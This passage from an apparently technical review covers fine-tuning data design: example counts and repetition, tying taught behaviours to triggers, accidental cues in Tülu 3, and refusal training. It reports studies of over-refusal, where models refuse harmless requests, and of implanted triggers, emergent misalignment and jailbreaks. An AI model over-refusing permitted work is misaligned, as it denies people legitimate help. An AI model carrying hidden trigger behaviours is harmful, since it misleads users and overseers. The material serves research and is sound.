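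A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture, and its accuracy rose steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% of the mixture or less, but reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. Longer training did not help at lower shares. At 20%, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times, and both still recalled almost none of the facts.

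If learning depended only on the number of exposures, halving the share would double the training time needed. Gu and colleagues found roughly this relation for shares above 40% in the smaller model. Below 40%, the time needed rose much faster as the share fell, and eventually faster than exponentially.

They attribute the threshold to the model's limited capacity. A model that minimises its total loss should store whatever lowers the loss most for the space it takes up. If the biographies are a small part of the mixture, each fact comes up too rarely to be worth storing, and the model lowers its loss more by using the space for web text. Larger models have more room, so their threshold is lower for the same set of biographies.

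This could reconcile the biography results with the trigger results. The smaller model's data contained 320,000 biographies, or 1.6 million separate facts, whereas a response to one phrase takes up very little capacity. A developer teaching a single habit is probably closer to the trigger case, and one teaching a product catalogue to a small model to the biography case. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies also used different models and measures.

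Gu and colleagues also found that when biographies make up a small share of the training mixture, training on a random subset of them or adding shorter rewrites of the same facts helps a model learn more. Both methods make each fact appear more often without raising the biographies' share of the mixture. Using fewer distinct examples can therefore increase the total number of facts a model learns.

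The share can also affect leakage when it has little effect on the intended behaviour, as with the web pages that Slocum and colleagues mixed into their synthetic documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a related result: the model's internal activations were less biased towards the implanted claim when training used fewer documents or included unrelated text.

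### New examples or more passes

With a fixed training budget, a developer can show the model many examples once or fewer examples several times. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about which is better.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long written solutions to problems, keeping the number of updates constant. Olmo3-7B, an open model, scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher across tests in mathematics and science after 128 passes over 400 examples than after one pass over 51,200. They chose the training step size to suit the single pass, so the comparison did not favour repetition.

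Part of the improvement came from the model learning to finish its replies. After one pass, it finished only 24% of them before running out of space, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. The examples showed how to end a solution from the first pass, but the model needed repetition to do it reliably. Repeating fewer examples more times helped only up to a point. The smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 29% accuracy after eight passes over 6,400 examples, but only 12% after 128 passes over 400. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping when the model predicts nearly every token of the training replies correctly.

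In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) recommend making about two passes over the training data and adding new examples rather than repeating the same ones more often. At the company Baseten, they trained Qwen and Llama models on data from four customers' tasks. For the same number of examples processed, using 10,000 different examples instead of repeating 5,000 lowered the loss on unseen examples in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 lowered it by a further 5.9% on average. With 5,000 examples, this loss was lowest after about two passes and then rose.

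The two studies differ more in their recommendations than in their results. In both, performance on the trained task could hold steady or improve while the loss on unseen examples got worse. That loss measures how well a model predicts particular replies, but a model can do the task well with different wording. A developer who stops training when the loss starts to rise may therefore stop before the behaviour is reliable.

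The main disagreement is about the side effects of repeating data. O'Neill and colleagues found that extra passes often made models worse at following general instructions. In the worst example they describe, Qwen3-8B's score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.73 after two passes over customer-support data to 0.34 after eight. On tasks where the model already scored poorly on this test, the score hardly changed. Kopiczko and colleagues found that repetition caused less forgetting than new data, but they measured forgetting with multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. They also started from models with no post-training, which had less instruction-following ability to lose.

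The loss of instruction-following is the more worrying result for conditional behaviour, because a model that follows instructions less reliably may keep showing a trained habit when the user asks for something else. Neither study measured this directly or varied how often a behaviour appeared outside its intended conditions.

### Choosing an amount

The studies do not give one amount that suits every behaviour, so a developer has to find the right amount by experiment. The developer can train separate copies of the model on, say, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 distinct examples, with each set including the previous one. Keeping the number of passes over the examples and their share of the training data constant shows the effect of the count, though the amount of ordinary data must then grow in proportion. After finding a promising count, the developer can vary the passes and the share separately.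 Repeating each run helps distinguish real differences from chance. The final tests should use the model intended for release, because the number of examples needed can change with model size.

For each version, the developer should plot two separate curves, one showing how often the behaviour appears in the intended context and the other how often it leaks into other contexts. The leakage tests should include prompts that closely resemble the training prompts but call for ordinary replies, and prompts on distant subjects. The developer should also include the original model's rates as a baseline for both curves.

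Suppose the formal legal assistant answers 60% of legal questions formally after 100 examples, 91% after 300 and 95% after 1,000. It answers 35% of cooking questions formally before training, and 36%, 40% and 68% at the same three points. Going from 300 to 1,000 examples therefore adds 4 percentage points of formality on legal questions, where the developer wants it, and 28 on cooking questions, where the developer doesn't. 300 examples is the better choice. If 91% is too low, the developer should add counterexamples about cooking along with any further legal answers.

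A single average can hide an effect that appears only in some contexts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o models trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers more often as the share of insecure code rose, but only under a system prompt about coding. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. Results for some questions also differed from the average trend, so the developer should check results by question as well as by context.

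## Controlling which cue the behaviour is tied to

A developer who has enough examples of a behaviour still has to tie it to the right feature of the prompt. That feature can be a rare token, a format, a topic, or a meaning that users might express in many different words.

### A rare token that brings out French

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, built a harmless example. They took 500 English requests and replies from a public data set, had another model translate 150 randomly chosen replies into French, and put an artificial marker containing the word SYNTH in front of the matching prompts. They left the other 350 examples in English, without the marker, and then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model, on all 500.

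The 350 ordinary examples are counterexamples to the rule "always answer in French". Because the marker was assigned to prompts at random, the two groups do not differ systematically in topic, length or anything else that the model could tie French to.

None of the ordinary examples contains an unfamiliar marker, so the data also fit the rule "answer in French whenever something odd precedes the question". To exclude that rule, a developer needs examples that pair a different marker with an English reply.

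| Rule | Marker, French reply | No marker, English reply | Different marker, English reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer in French | Fits | Contradicts | Contradicts |
| Answer in French after any odd marker | Fits | Fits | Contradicts |
| Answer in French after this marker only | Fits | Fits | Fits |

To measure how much the model's use of French depended on the marker, Kutsyk and Zieliński gave it new prompts with and without the marker. A language detector gave each reply a score from 0 to 1 for its confidence that the reply was in French, and they subtracted the average score without the marker from the average with it. The difference was 0.00 after 10 of the 160 training steps, 0.26 after 100 and 0.96 at the end. Most of the change came after step 100, so a developer who stopped there might have blamed the data for the small difference.

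Looking at both averages as well as their difference helps show what has gone wrong. A difference of 0.26 could mean that the model hardly ever answers in French, or that it often does so both with and without the marker. The first problem calls for more training or more marked examples, and the second for more counterexamples.

### Counterexamples with the wrong trigger

Researchers sometimes call counterexamples with a wrong trigger "designed negatives". *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes models with implanted behaviours, whose training sets include prompts with mismatched triggers as well as general chat. Kutsyk and Zieliński reused some of these sets, and they show how triggers other than rare tokens work.

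In one set, the trigger is a format. When a prompt includes a personal aside in brackets, such as "(My friend Li mentioned this yesterday.)", the model lays out its answer as a computer terminal session. In another set, the trigger is a type of task. When a user asks the model to count the words in a sentence, it rephrases the request as an appeal for cooperation before giving the number. About half of the examples in each set do not show the behaviour, including roughly 1,000 designed to contain unused or borrowed triggers.

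Without such examples, a model trained on the bracketed aside could learn to respond to any brackets, any mention of a friend, or any remark unrelated to the question. A bracketed note about units of measurement, followed by an ordinary answer, would count against responding to any brackets. If the developer wants the brackets to be essential, a personal remark without them, also followed by an ordinary answer, would count against the other two.

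The developer also has to decide what reply a counterexample should teach. An ordinary reply from another model may bring in that model's style along with the lesson about the trigger. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) avoids this by using the original model's own predictions as the target. Its loss for a prompt x depends on the type of example:

L(x) = L_SFT(M′(x), y) if x contains the true trigger,

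L(x) = KL(M′(x) ‖ M(x)) if x contains a wrong trigger or none.

M is the original model and M′ is the model being trained. L_SFT is the usual loss for a demonstration with reply y. The KL term is the divergence between the two models' predictions, and it penalises any departure from M. In the total loss, examples with the true trigger and examples with a wrong trigger each have a weight of 1, and examples with no trigger have a weight of 5.

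This loss pulls the model towards its original expression rate, which may not be zero. For the legal assistant, the KL term would tend to keep the share of formal answers about cooking at its original 35%, whereas training on informal cooking answers would push that share towards zero. The better choice depends on whether the developer wants to preserve the model's behaviour outside legal questions or change it.

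Counterexamples also need variety. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) provides some evidence from inoculation prompting, in which training prompts openly ask for an unwanted trait and the developer later removes the request. In each run, 5% of the examples were clean. The researchers paired these with the same request as the other examples, the single prompt "You are a helpful assistant", or a range of neutral prompts.

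In an experiment on poetic style, the single neutral prompt led to more leakage than using the request throughout, and varied neutral prompts led to less leakage than the single one. A model trained with only one neutral prompt may learn to behave normally after that prompt but learn little about how to behave after others. In a second experiment, on dangerous medical advice, the difference between one neutral prompt and many was uncertain.

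### Training without any ordinary examples

In the Bayesian example at the start, a model that saw only cued examples showed the behaviour almost everywhere. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, found nearly the opposite. He fine-tuned three models on 1,247 examples of bad medical advice and no harmless examples. Each prompt ended with an instruction to reply between a start tag and an end tag, and each harmful reply was between those tags.

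Saxena then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as world leader, and sampled 50 replies to each. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Across the three models, 0.0–1.0% of replies were misaligned without the tag instruction and 12.2–22.8% with it. Saxena repeated the experiment with risky financial advice and with recommendations for extreme sports.

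| Training data | Model | Misaligned without trigger | Misaligned with trigger | First rate as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% | 0% |
| Medicine | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% | 2% |
| Medicine | Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% | 8% |
| Finance | Qwen 2.5 14B | 16.25% | 40.00% | 41% |
| Finance | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.75% | 21.25% | 65% |
| Finance | Gemma 3 12B | 6.25% | 32.50% | 19% |
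| Sports | Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.50% | 25.00% | 10% |
| Sports | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25% | 8.75% | 14% |
| Sports | Gemma 3 12B | 2.50% | 26.25% | 10% |

The last column roughly connects these results to the mixture of rules. Suppose the model follows either "always be misaligned" or "be misaligned after the trigger", and both rules produce misalignment equally often when the trigger is present. The misalignment rate without the trigger divided by the rate with it then estimates the weight of the "always" rule. By this measure, that rule had almost no weight in the medical models but considerable weight in the financial ones.

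For medicine, Saxena also added harmless examples to the training data. The rates hardly changed, at 0.2–0.5% without the trigger and 11.8–21.8% with it. He concludes that the trigger is enough to create the boundary and that mixing harmful and harmless data plays no role.

### Do ordinary examples matter, then?

The models' earlier training may reconcile these results. The Bayesian example gives "always show the behaviour" a high starting weight, which would suit a behaviour that nothing in the model's past opposes. Saxena's models had already been post-trained as assistants, which included a great many harmless replies to ordinary questions. A rule of constant harm conflicts with all of that training, but a rule of harm inside unusual tags conflicts with very little of it. Earlier training may have supplied the counterexamples that the fine-tuning data lacked.

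This would not help much with a behaviour like formality, which ordinary post-training doesn't discourage. It also doesn't explain why the financial models leaked more than the medical ones. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return appear throughout general knowledge, so harmful financial advice is harder to keep separate. He did not test this explanation, and he reports the comparison with harmless data only for medicine, where there was hardly any leakage left to reduce.

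The choice of questions also limits the conclusion. Saxena tested whether training on bad advice had led to general misalignment, using questions far from the training topic. He did not report how often the models gave bad medical advice when asked a medical question without the tags. That rate could be much higher than the one he measured, because such questions closely resemble the training prompts. A developer who wants to confine the taught behaviour itself, rather than a side effect of it, needs to know that rate.

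Experiments with irrelevant prompts support the idea that a model can tie what it learns to any constant feature of the training data. The research post *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* covers seven set-ups. Some of them added a fixed, irrelevant sentence to every training prompt, such as a fact about Venus or a claim to be a perfume designer in New York. In one set-up, about 10,000 examples taught pairs of habits, such as answering in French and in a playful tone. Training with an irrelevant sentence partly or fully suppressed some of these habits when later prompts left the sentence out.

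The effect was moderate in four other set-ups and inconclusive in one. In the last set-up, where the model learned to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant sentences made the habits carry over more strongly to other kinds of prompt, and the post doesn't explain why. Each data point came from a single training run. Together with Saxena's results, these experiments show that a constant feature can become a trigger without any contrasting examples, but they give developers no reliable way to predict when it will.

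Leaving out ordinary examples is therefore risky. A behaviour meant for one setting may spread to others, as it did with the financial data, and a behaviour meant for every setting may become tied to the system prompt that accompanied all the training examples. According to the same post, even the special tokens that mark where a system prompt begins and ends can have this effect, so varying the prompt's wording may not be enough. If users will sometimes talk to the model without a system prompt, some of the training examples should have no system prompt either.

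### How far a trigger stretches

A classical backdoor, a trigger that an attacker plants in a model, often stops working when a single character changes. Saxena's triggers still worked when reworded. One Qwen model gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time with the original tag instruction, 11.2% with a close rewording and 10.0% with a vaguer one. He also trained a model with an instruction to start its replies with "it looks like a duck". That instruction produced misalignment in 17.5% of replies, and versions that mentioned quacking, walking or probably being a duck produced it in 23.8%, 17.5% and 15.0%.

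Saxena takes this as evidence that the model responds to the meaning of a trigger rather than its surface form. But the tests don't separate the two very well, because the reworded instructions still named the same tags and all the duck phrases still contained the word "duck". The instructions also shape the start of the reply, so a model that follows them soon has the familiar tag or phrase in its own text, as in training. The duck, finance and sports rates are all consistent with samples of 80 replies, although Saxena describes 400 per condition. With 80 replies, the gap between 17.5% and 23.8% would be five replies.

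*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* provides stronger evidence that wording isn't the only factor. It examines which prompts bring back a behaviour that a change of prompt had suppressed. Similarity in wording to the training prompts only partly predicted which prompts did so. Prompts were more likely to bring the behaviour back when they produced internal activations similar to those produced by the training prompts.

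Tests of a trigger meant to depend on meaning, such as "the user is asking about the law", should include legal questions that share no distinctive words with the training prompts. They should also include prompts that use legal words for something else, such as a request for the plot of a courtroom drama. Both kinds of prompt also make good training examples, with formal answers to the legal questions and ordinary answers to the other prompts.

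### Cues nobody chose

An accidental cue is a trigger that a model learns from its training data without anyone intending it. Developers usually build post-training data by combining many smaller sets, each of which tends to have its own vocabulary, layout and typical length. Murray and colleagues call the result chunky post-training, because a model can use these superficial features to work out which chunk a prompt resembles and reply as the examples in that chunk do. The examples in each set may be sensible, and someone who reads only the coding data, for instance, can't tell that its formal vocabulary is rare in the other sets.

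Murray and colleagues looked for such cues in Tülu 3, a set of models that a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Meta's Llama 3.1 (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, *Tülu 3*, 2024). The training data include about 940,000 demonstrations. Murray and colleagues found failures with a search tool called SURF, then traced them to the demonstrations with a second tool, TURF.

Before TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) can be used, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and ten of every reply, such as "provides code examples". An embedding model converts each description into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups, which puts "informal tone" and "casual register" together. Murray and colleagues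 first tried embedding whole prompts, but that made it hard to separate a prompt's subject from its style.

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code, and the model writes a long answer full of code. TURF traces the failure in four steps:

1. One language model writes ten descriptions of the faulty reply without knowing what is wrong with it. A second, which does know, picks the three that best account for the failure, such as "provides extensive code examples".
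2. For each of these, the tool retrieves the 1,000 most similar reply descriptions from the training data.
3. It looks up the prompts that led to those training replies and counts how often each group of prompt descriptions appears among them.
4. It describes the user's prompt in the same way, and names as the suspected trigger the description whose group has the highest count.

In the mergesort case, "mentions a programming concept" had a count of 847 out of 1,000, "mentions Python" had 312 and "is in Korean" had 3. The first model is not shown the failure because a model that was shown it tended to write "didn't follow instructions", which does not indicate what to search for.

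The count isn't adjusted for how common a feature is in the data as a whole. A feature shared by nearly all the training prompts, such as being a polite request, would score highly for almost any behaviour. A developer could correct for this by dividing each count by the number expected from the feature's overall frequency. The result would still be only a correlation, and testing it requires changing the prompt or the training data.

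### What the Tülu 3 data taught by accident

Tülu 3 sometimes responds with code to questions about language when the questions contain formal words. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those come from a single coding dataset. Formal and elaborate vocabulary had a TURF count of 831 out of 1,000 for replies with extensive code.

LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, had a more damaging effect. One set of maths problems makes up 6.8% of the demonstrations. LaTeX appears in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other maths sets, and 65% of its replies use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these replies it may invent the program's output.

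To test the link, Murray and colleagues added LaTeX formatting to questions from another maths collection without changing the questions' meaning. Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented output was often wrong. The habit persisted through a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems.

A similar test used the layout of some information-extraction exercises, which contain phrases like "You will be shown" and usually ask for a one-word answer. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in this layout but didn't ask for short answers. Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average, often omitting the working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The length and accuracy of replies from Qwen2-7B, the comparison model, changed little, so the new layout probably hadn't just made the questions harder.

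Small groups of examples had effects too. About 0.02% of the data, 220 prompts, teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 made it. The finished model sometimes said that Ai2 had also made other companies' models. The 220 examples fit "Ai2 makes AI models" as well as they fit "Ai2 made me", and a few training examples about who made Claude or Llama would have distinguished the two. TURF's count for this case was only 212 out of 1,000, but a low count can still point to the cause because so few examples mention the model's maker.

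In another case, the assistant declines to give technical details of the iPhone 13 in several demonstrations. The model learned to refuse a range of harmless questions about that phone, so it had tied the refusal to the product's name instead of the confidentiality of the information. A keyword search was enough to find the cause, as it often is when the cue is a name or a rare word.

Murray and colleagues measured the effects of three accidental cues in the versions of Tülu 3 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, which share the same demonstrations. One of the cues was a question in Malay or Indonesian, which the models tended to answer very briefly. The effects were significant at every size, though the smallest model followed the cues most consistently.

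### Changing the data to test the cause

Murray and colleagues tested some of these explanations with ablations, in which they retrained a model with part of its data removed or altered. The simplest ablation concerned a harmless phrase, "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 often puts at the end of its solutions to two-part maths problems. In its training data, 93% of replies to prompts with that structure include the phrase, and more than 100,000 examples show the pattern.

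Models trained without the phrase never used it, so it hadn't come from pre-training. When Murray and colleagues varied the numbers of two-part problems with and without the phrase, the model learned to add it at a rate that depended on the mixture, rather than always or never. Correcting only some of the training data may therefore reduce the behaviour without eliminating it.

Tülu 3's denials of true inventions, such as Franklin's lightning rod, stem from an attempt to teach a behaviour that developers actually want. The roughly 250 corrections behind them belong to CoCoNot, a set of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to question users' assumptions and to agree with them less readily. Besides adding questions about true inventions, which reduced the denials, Murray and colleagues tried two other changes:

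- Using fewer corrections of false claims made the model deny true ones less often.
- Leaving CoCoNot out of the rest of the mixture lowered the background rate of denials as the number of invention examples varied.

The last result shows that an accidental cue can depend on more than one set of data. The invention questions gave the model a format for denying claims, and the wider set seems to have made it more likely to contradict users in general. A developer who looked only at the 250 examples would miss part of the cause.

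The models still rejected nearly all false claims in every condition, so the corrections may have been largely unnecessary to teach that behaviour. If so, removing them had little downside. If the model can't already perform a behaviour, removing the examples would also remove what teaches it, and adding counterexamples would be safer. Dropping the wider set is the least targeted change, because its other examples teach the model to question many kinds of false assumptions. Murray and colleagues do not rank these remedies, and they call for more research on them.

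Another experiment showed that the cue included the question's position in the conversation as well as its wording. The model denied true inventions most often when the question came first. Any earlier exchanges reduced the denials, even when those exchanges were denials too. Ten earlier denials lowered the rate more than one correct acceptance did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the behaviour for a short question with nothing before it, and that extra text makes the prompt less like that case. A test with a long system prompt could therefore miss a cue that would show up without one.

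Murray and colleagues studied only single replies, not longer conversations. TURF also traces behaviour only to demonstrations, although Tülu 3 went through two further stages of training, one on comparisons between replies and one on rewards for correct answers. When the researchers measured some cues after each stage, the effects grew in some cases and shrank in others, with no predictable pattern, but they generally did not disappear. The ablations left out the full reinforcement learning process, so they are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size in a finished assistant.

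### Checking a mixture before training

A developer can look for accidental cues before training by listing each source's surface features and comparing them with the kinds of reply it contains. Useful features include length, layout, language, formality, recurring phrases, special notation, and whether there is a system prompt. Kinds of reply might include code, refusals, corrections, one-word answers and whatever new behaviour the developer is adding. Simple searches can find many of these features, and a language model can describe the rest, as in TURF.

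The next step is to count how often each feature occurs with each kind of reply across the whole mixture. Suppose the legal assistant's data contain 2,000 formal answers to legal questions and 18,000 ordinary answers to other questions. Sorting the prompts by length might give these invented numbers:

| Prompt | Formal replies | Ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, long | 1,900 | 0 |
| Legal, short | 100 | 0 |
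| Other, long | 0 | 150 |
| Other, short | 0 | 17,850 |

Replies to long prompts are formal in 1,900 of 2,050 cases (93%), compared with 0.6% for short prompts. The rule "be formal when the prompt is long" is wrong for only 250 of the 20,000 examples, so a model could rely on length and still do well in training. Adding 850 short legal questions with formal answers and 850 long questions on other subjects with ordinary answers would fix this by filling the two nearly empty groups. The rule would then be wrong for 1,950 of 21,700 examples, or 9%. Long prompts would still have formal replies more often than short ones, which is acceptable as long as the training data include plenty of examples where the rule is wrong.

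Filtering can create the same problem, so this check should come after any filtering. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) deliberately creates such a cue in restaurant reviews. The researchers kept only positive reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance and negative reviews that didn't. A model trained on the 4,038 remaining examples learned to predict a positive opinion whenever the word "ambiance" appeared. The filter taught this shortcut by removing the reviews that contradicted it, without falsifying any. A quality filter could do the same by accident if, say, it discarded most of the short legal answers for lack of detail.

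With many features and many kinds of reply, some pairs will coincide by chance, and fixing all of them isn't practical. The developer can start with the pairs where a mistake would do the most harm. To test them, the developer can train a small version of the model and add the suspected feature to new prompts without changing their meaning, as Murray and colleagues did with LaTeX. If the expression rate rises, the feature is a trigger. If it doesn't, the coincidence may be harmless, but the developer should repeat the test on the final model.

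New counterexamples need the same check as the original data. If one language model writes all 850 long ordinary examples from a single template, they will have a recognisable style, and the assistant may learn to be informal only when a long prompt has that style. Taking the examples from several sources, or from real users' questions, makes this less likely.

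## Teaching refusals without over-refusal

Researchers have measured overcorrection more closely for refusal than for any other behaviour. Kim and Kim (2026) illustrate the problem in *Refuse without Refusal*. A model trained to refuse "How do I shoot someone?" often also refuses "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which it should answer.

The usual way to teach refusals is to add harmful prompts paired with refusals to ordinary fine-tuning data, as Bianchi and colleagues did in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, making these pairs about 5% of the data was often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts. However, the resulting models could also refuse harmless requests. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues also released in 2023, measures this with 250 harmless prompts written by hand to look harmful. Later test sets are larger, and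 studies from 2026 examine which features of the training data cause the false refusals.

### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Suppose a training example pairs a refusal with a prompt that asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Only part of the prompt is harmful, but training makes a refusal more likely given all of it, including the request for steps, the cabinet and the office. Unless harmless examples share these features, the model may learn to refuse harmless questions about filing cabinets.

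Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call such harmless features refusal triggers. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt and keep the rest, which turned the burglary question into one about retrieving documents legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which rarely refuses anything, refused 4% of these cleaned prompts before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included harmless examples, which carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71%.

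GPT-4o also rewrote the cleaned prompts to be less and less like the originals. The model trained with harmless examples refused 45% of the rewrites least like the originals. The model trained only on refusals refused 96% of them, so it had learned to refuse almost regardless of the prompt.

Shared words are only part of the explanation. Xue and colleagues found that the everyday requests a Llama 2 model refused produced internal activations closer to those of the cleaned prompts than the requests it answered did. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* makes a similar point using K, the term in Ren and Sutherland's equation that measures how similar two prompts are to the network. K between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes was high and hardly changed during fine-tuning, so training on each refusal of a harmful prompt kept pushing the model towards refusing the lookalikes too. The researchers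 estimated K from only 25 prompts of each kind.

### Measuring both errors

Evaluations of refusal should compare how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, because a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Kim and Kim found that Mistral-7B-Instruct, a released assistant, answered 96% of XSTest's harmless prompts but also complied with 69% of the harmful prompts in another test.

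The way researchers count refusals affects the measured rates of both refusal and over-refusal. Xue and colleagues searched replies for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses refusals worded differently. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, checked the six replies to harmful prompts that their automatic count had not classed as refusals, and found that only one was a real failure. Kim and Kim used a language model as a judge and didn't count partial or overcautious answers as compliance.

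These differences make it risky to compare numbers across studies. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts after Kim and Kim's standard refusal training, while Llama 3 8B answered 79% in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. Part of the gap may come from the stricter judge. Refusals also made up 20% of the training examples in Kim and Kim's study, but under 5% in the other.

### Matching the harmless examples

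Counterexamples are the obvious remedy, and they work better when they resemble the harmful prompts. Xue and colleagues compared two sets of harmless training data. One was about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and replies. The other was 248 examples made from the cleaned versions of the harmful training prompts, with helpful answers. The results for the uncensored Llama 3 model were:

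| Test | Before training | Refusals plus 22,000 general examples | Refusals plus 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database queries refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Harmless lookalikes refused (OR-Bench) | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples greatly reduced false refusals, but the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by 7 percentage points. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings the refusal rate below its original level, but in their own results the rate is above that level on nearly every test.

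Xue and colleagues' model refused 96% of school maths problems after training on 22,000 ordinary examples, which is an extreme result. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* used a similar amount of data from the same collection, and its models refused only 28% to 66% of harmless prompts that look harmful, even on OR-Bench. Something else in Xue and colleagues' method, perhaps the choice of an uncensored model, probably made the ordinary data look worse than they usually are.

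A more direct comparison also supports matching. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from more distant rewrites, the model refused 55% to 60% of everyday requests instead of 21%. It also answered fewer harmful requests, about 4% instead of 8%. Matched examples reduced safety more under reinforcement learning, where the model answered 25% of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 8% when the harmless data were general.

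In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) studied jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play, to get past a model's refusals. They sampled 64 replies from Llama 3 8B to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and had three other models judge whether the replies were harmful. They kept the 2,388 prompts that produced both harmful and safe replies, and used one of the model's own safe replies as the training target for each. They trained one version of the model on the half of these prompts that most often produced harmful replies, and another on a random half.

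They then repeated both runs, adding one harmless prompt in the form of a jailbreak after every harmful prompt. They again used the model's own answers as targets. The ranges in this table cover both halves and, for jailbreak-shaped prompts, two test sets.

| Test | Original model | Hard prompts only | Hard and harmless prompts, 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (WildJailbreak) | 11.5% | 2.1–3.1% | 5.1–7.9% |
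| Successful attacks (WildGuardMix) | 3.2% | 0.3–0.9% | 2.9–4.4% |
| Harmless jailbreak-shaped prompts refused | 20–22% | 74–84% | 30–51% |
| Plain harmless prompts refused | 4.5% | 32–36% | 14–17% |

Training on the model's own replies evidently did not stop it from refusing harmless prompts too. Most of the increase in refusals of jailbreak-shaped prompts came from training on the harmful prompts, since training on the same number of ordinary prompts raised these refusals by only 8 to 10 points.

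The mixture reversed much of the over-refusal, but the model still refused more harmless prompts than it had originally. On WildGuardMix, the version trained on a random half was slightly less safe than the original model, so the mixture eliminated the safety gain there. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama did worse, refusing 90% to 94% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks after training on hard prompts alone, and 52% to 72% with the mixture.

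In the 1:1 mixture on the 8B model, training on the hardest prompts led to fewer successful attacks on WildJailbreak than training on random prompts (5.1% against 7.9%), but more refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks (49–51% against 30–40%). Gupta and colleagues argue that ordinary harmless prompts would help less than these lookalikes because over-refusal concerns prompts that look like attacks. That is plausible, and Xue and colleagues' results support it, but Gupta and colleagues did not test it with a mixture of hard prompts and ordinary harmless ones.

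### Separating the prompts before teaching refusal

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports a less encouraging test of lookalikes. Its basic training set held 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Adding XSTest's 250 harmless prompts helped one model but did little for two others. The small share of lookalikes may explain the weak effect. If each prompt appeared once, they made up only about 1% of the mixture, whereas half of Gupta and colleagues' examples were lookalikes.

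The paper's remedy is a separate stage before refusal training. It trains the model to represent harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes differently, using 500 of the former and 250 of the latter, without teaching it any replies. A contrastive loss, which compares examples in pairs, pushes apart the activations of prompts from different groups at a middle layer, most strongly for the pairs that are still most alike. Later layers stay fixed.

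This should reduce K as well as the similarity of the activations. If the later layers are fixed, and under some further assumptions, the paper proves that

‖K(x′, x)‖ ≤ c · h(x′)ᵀ Q h(x) + a small remainder.

Here h(x) is the list of activations for prompt x at the chosen layer, Q is a matrix that weights them, and c is a constant. Reducing the weighted similarity on the right lowers the upper bound on K, so later refusals of x should have less effect on x′. Measurements of K after this stage confirmed that harmful prompts and lookalikes had become much less similar.

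| Model | Training | OR-Bench lookalikes answered | Safe replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Basic | 72% | 72% |
| | Basic plus lookalikes | 69% | 77% |
| | Contrastive stage, then basic | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Basic | 34% | 95% |
| | Basic plus lookalikes | 53% | 95% |
| | Contrastive stage, then basic | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | Basic | 59% | 93% |
| | Basic plus lookalikes | 59% | 91% |
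| | Contrastive stage, then basic | 85% | 91% |

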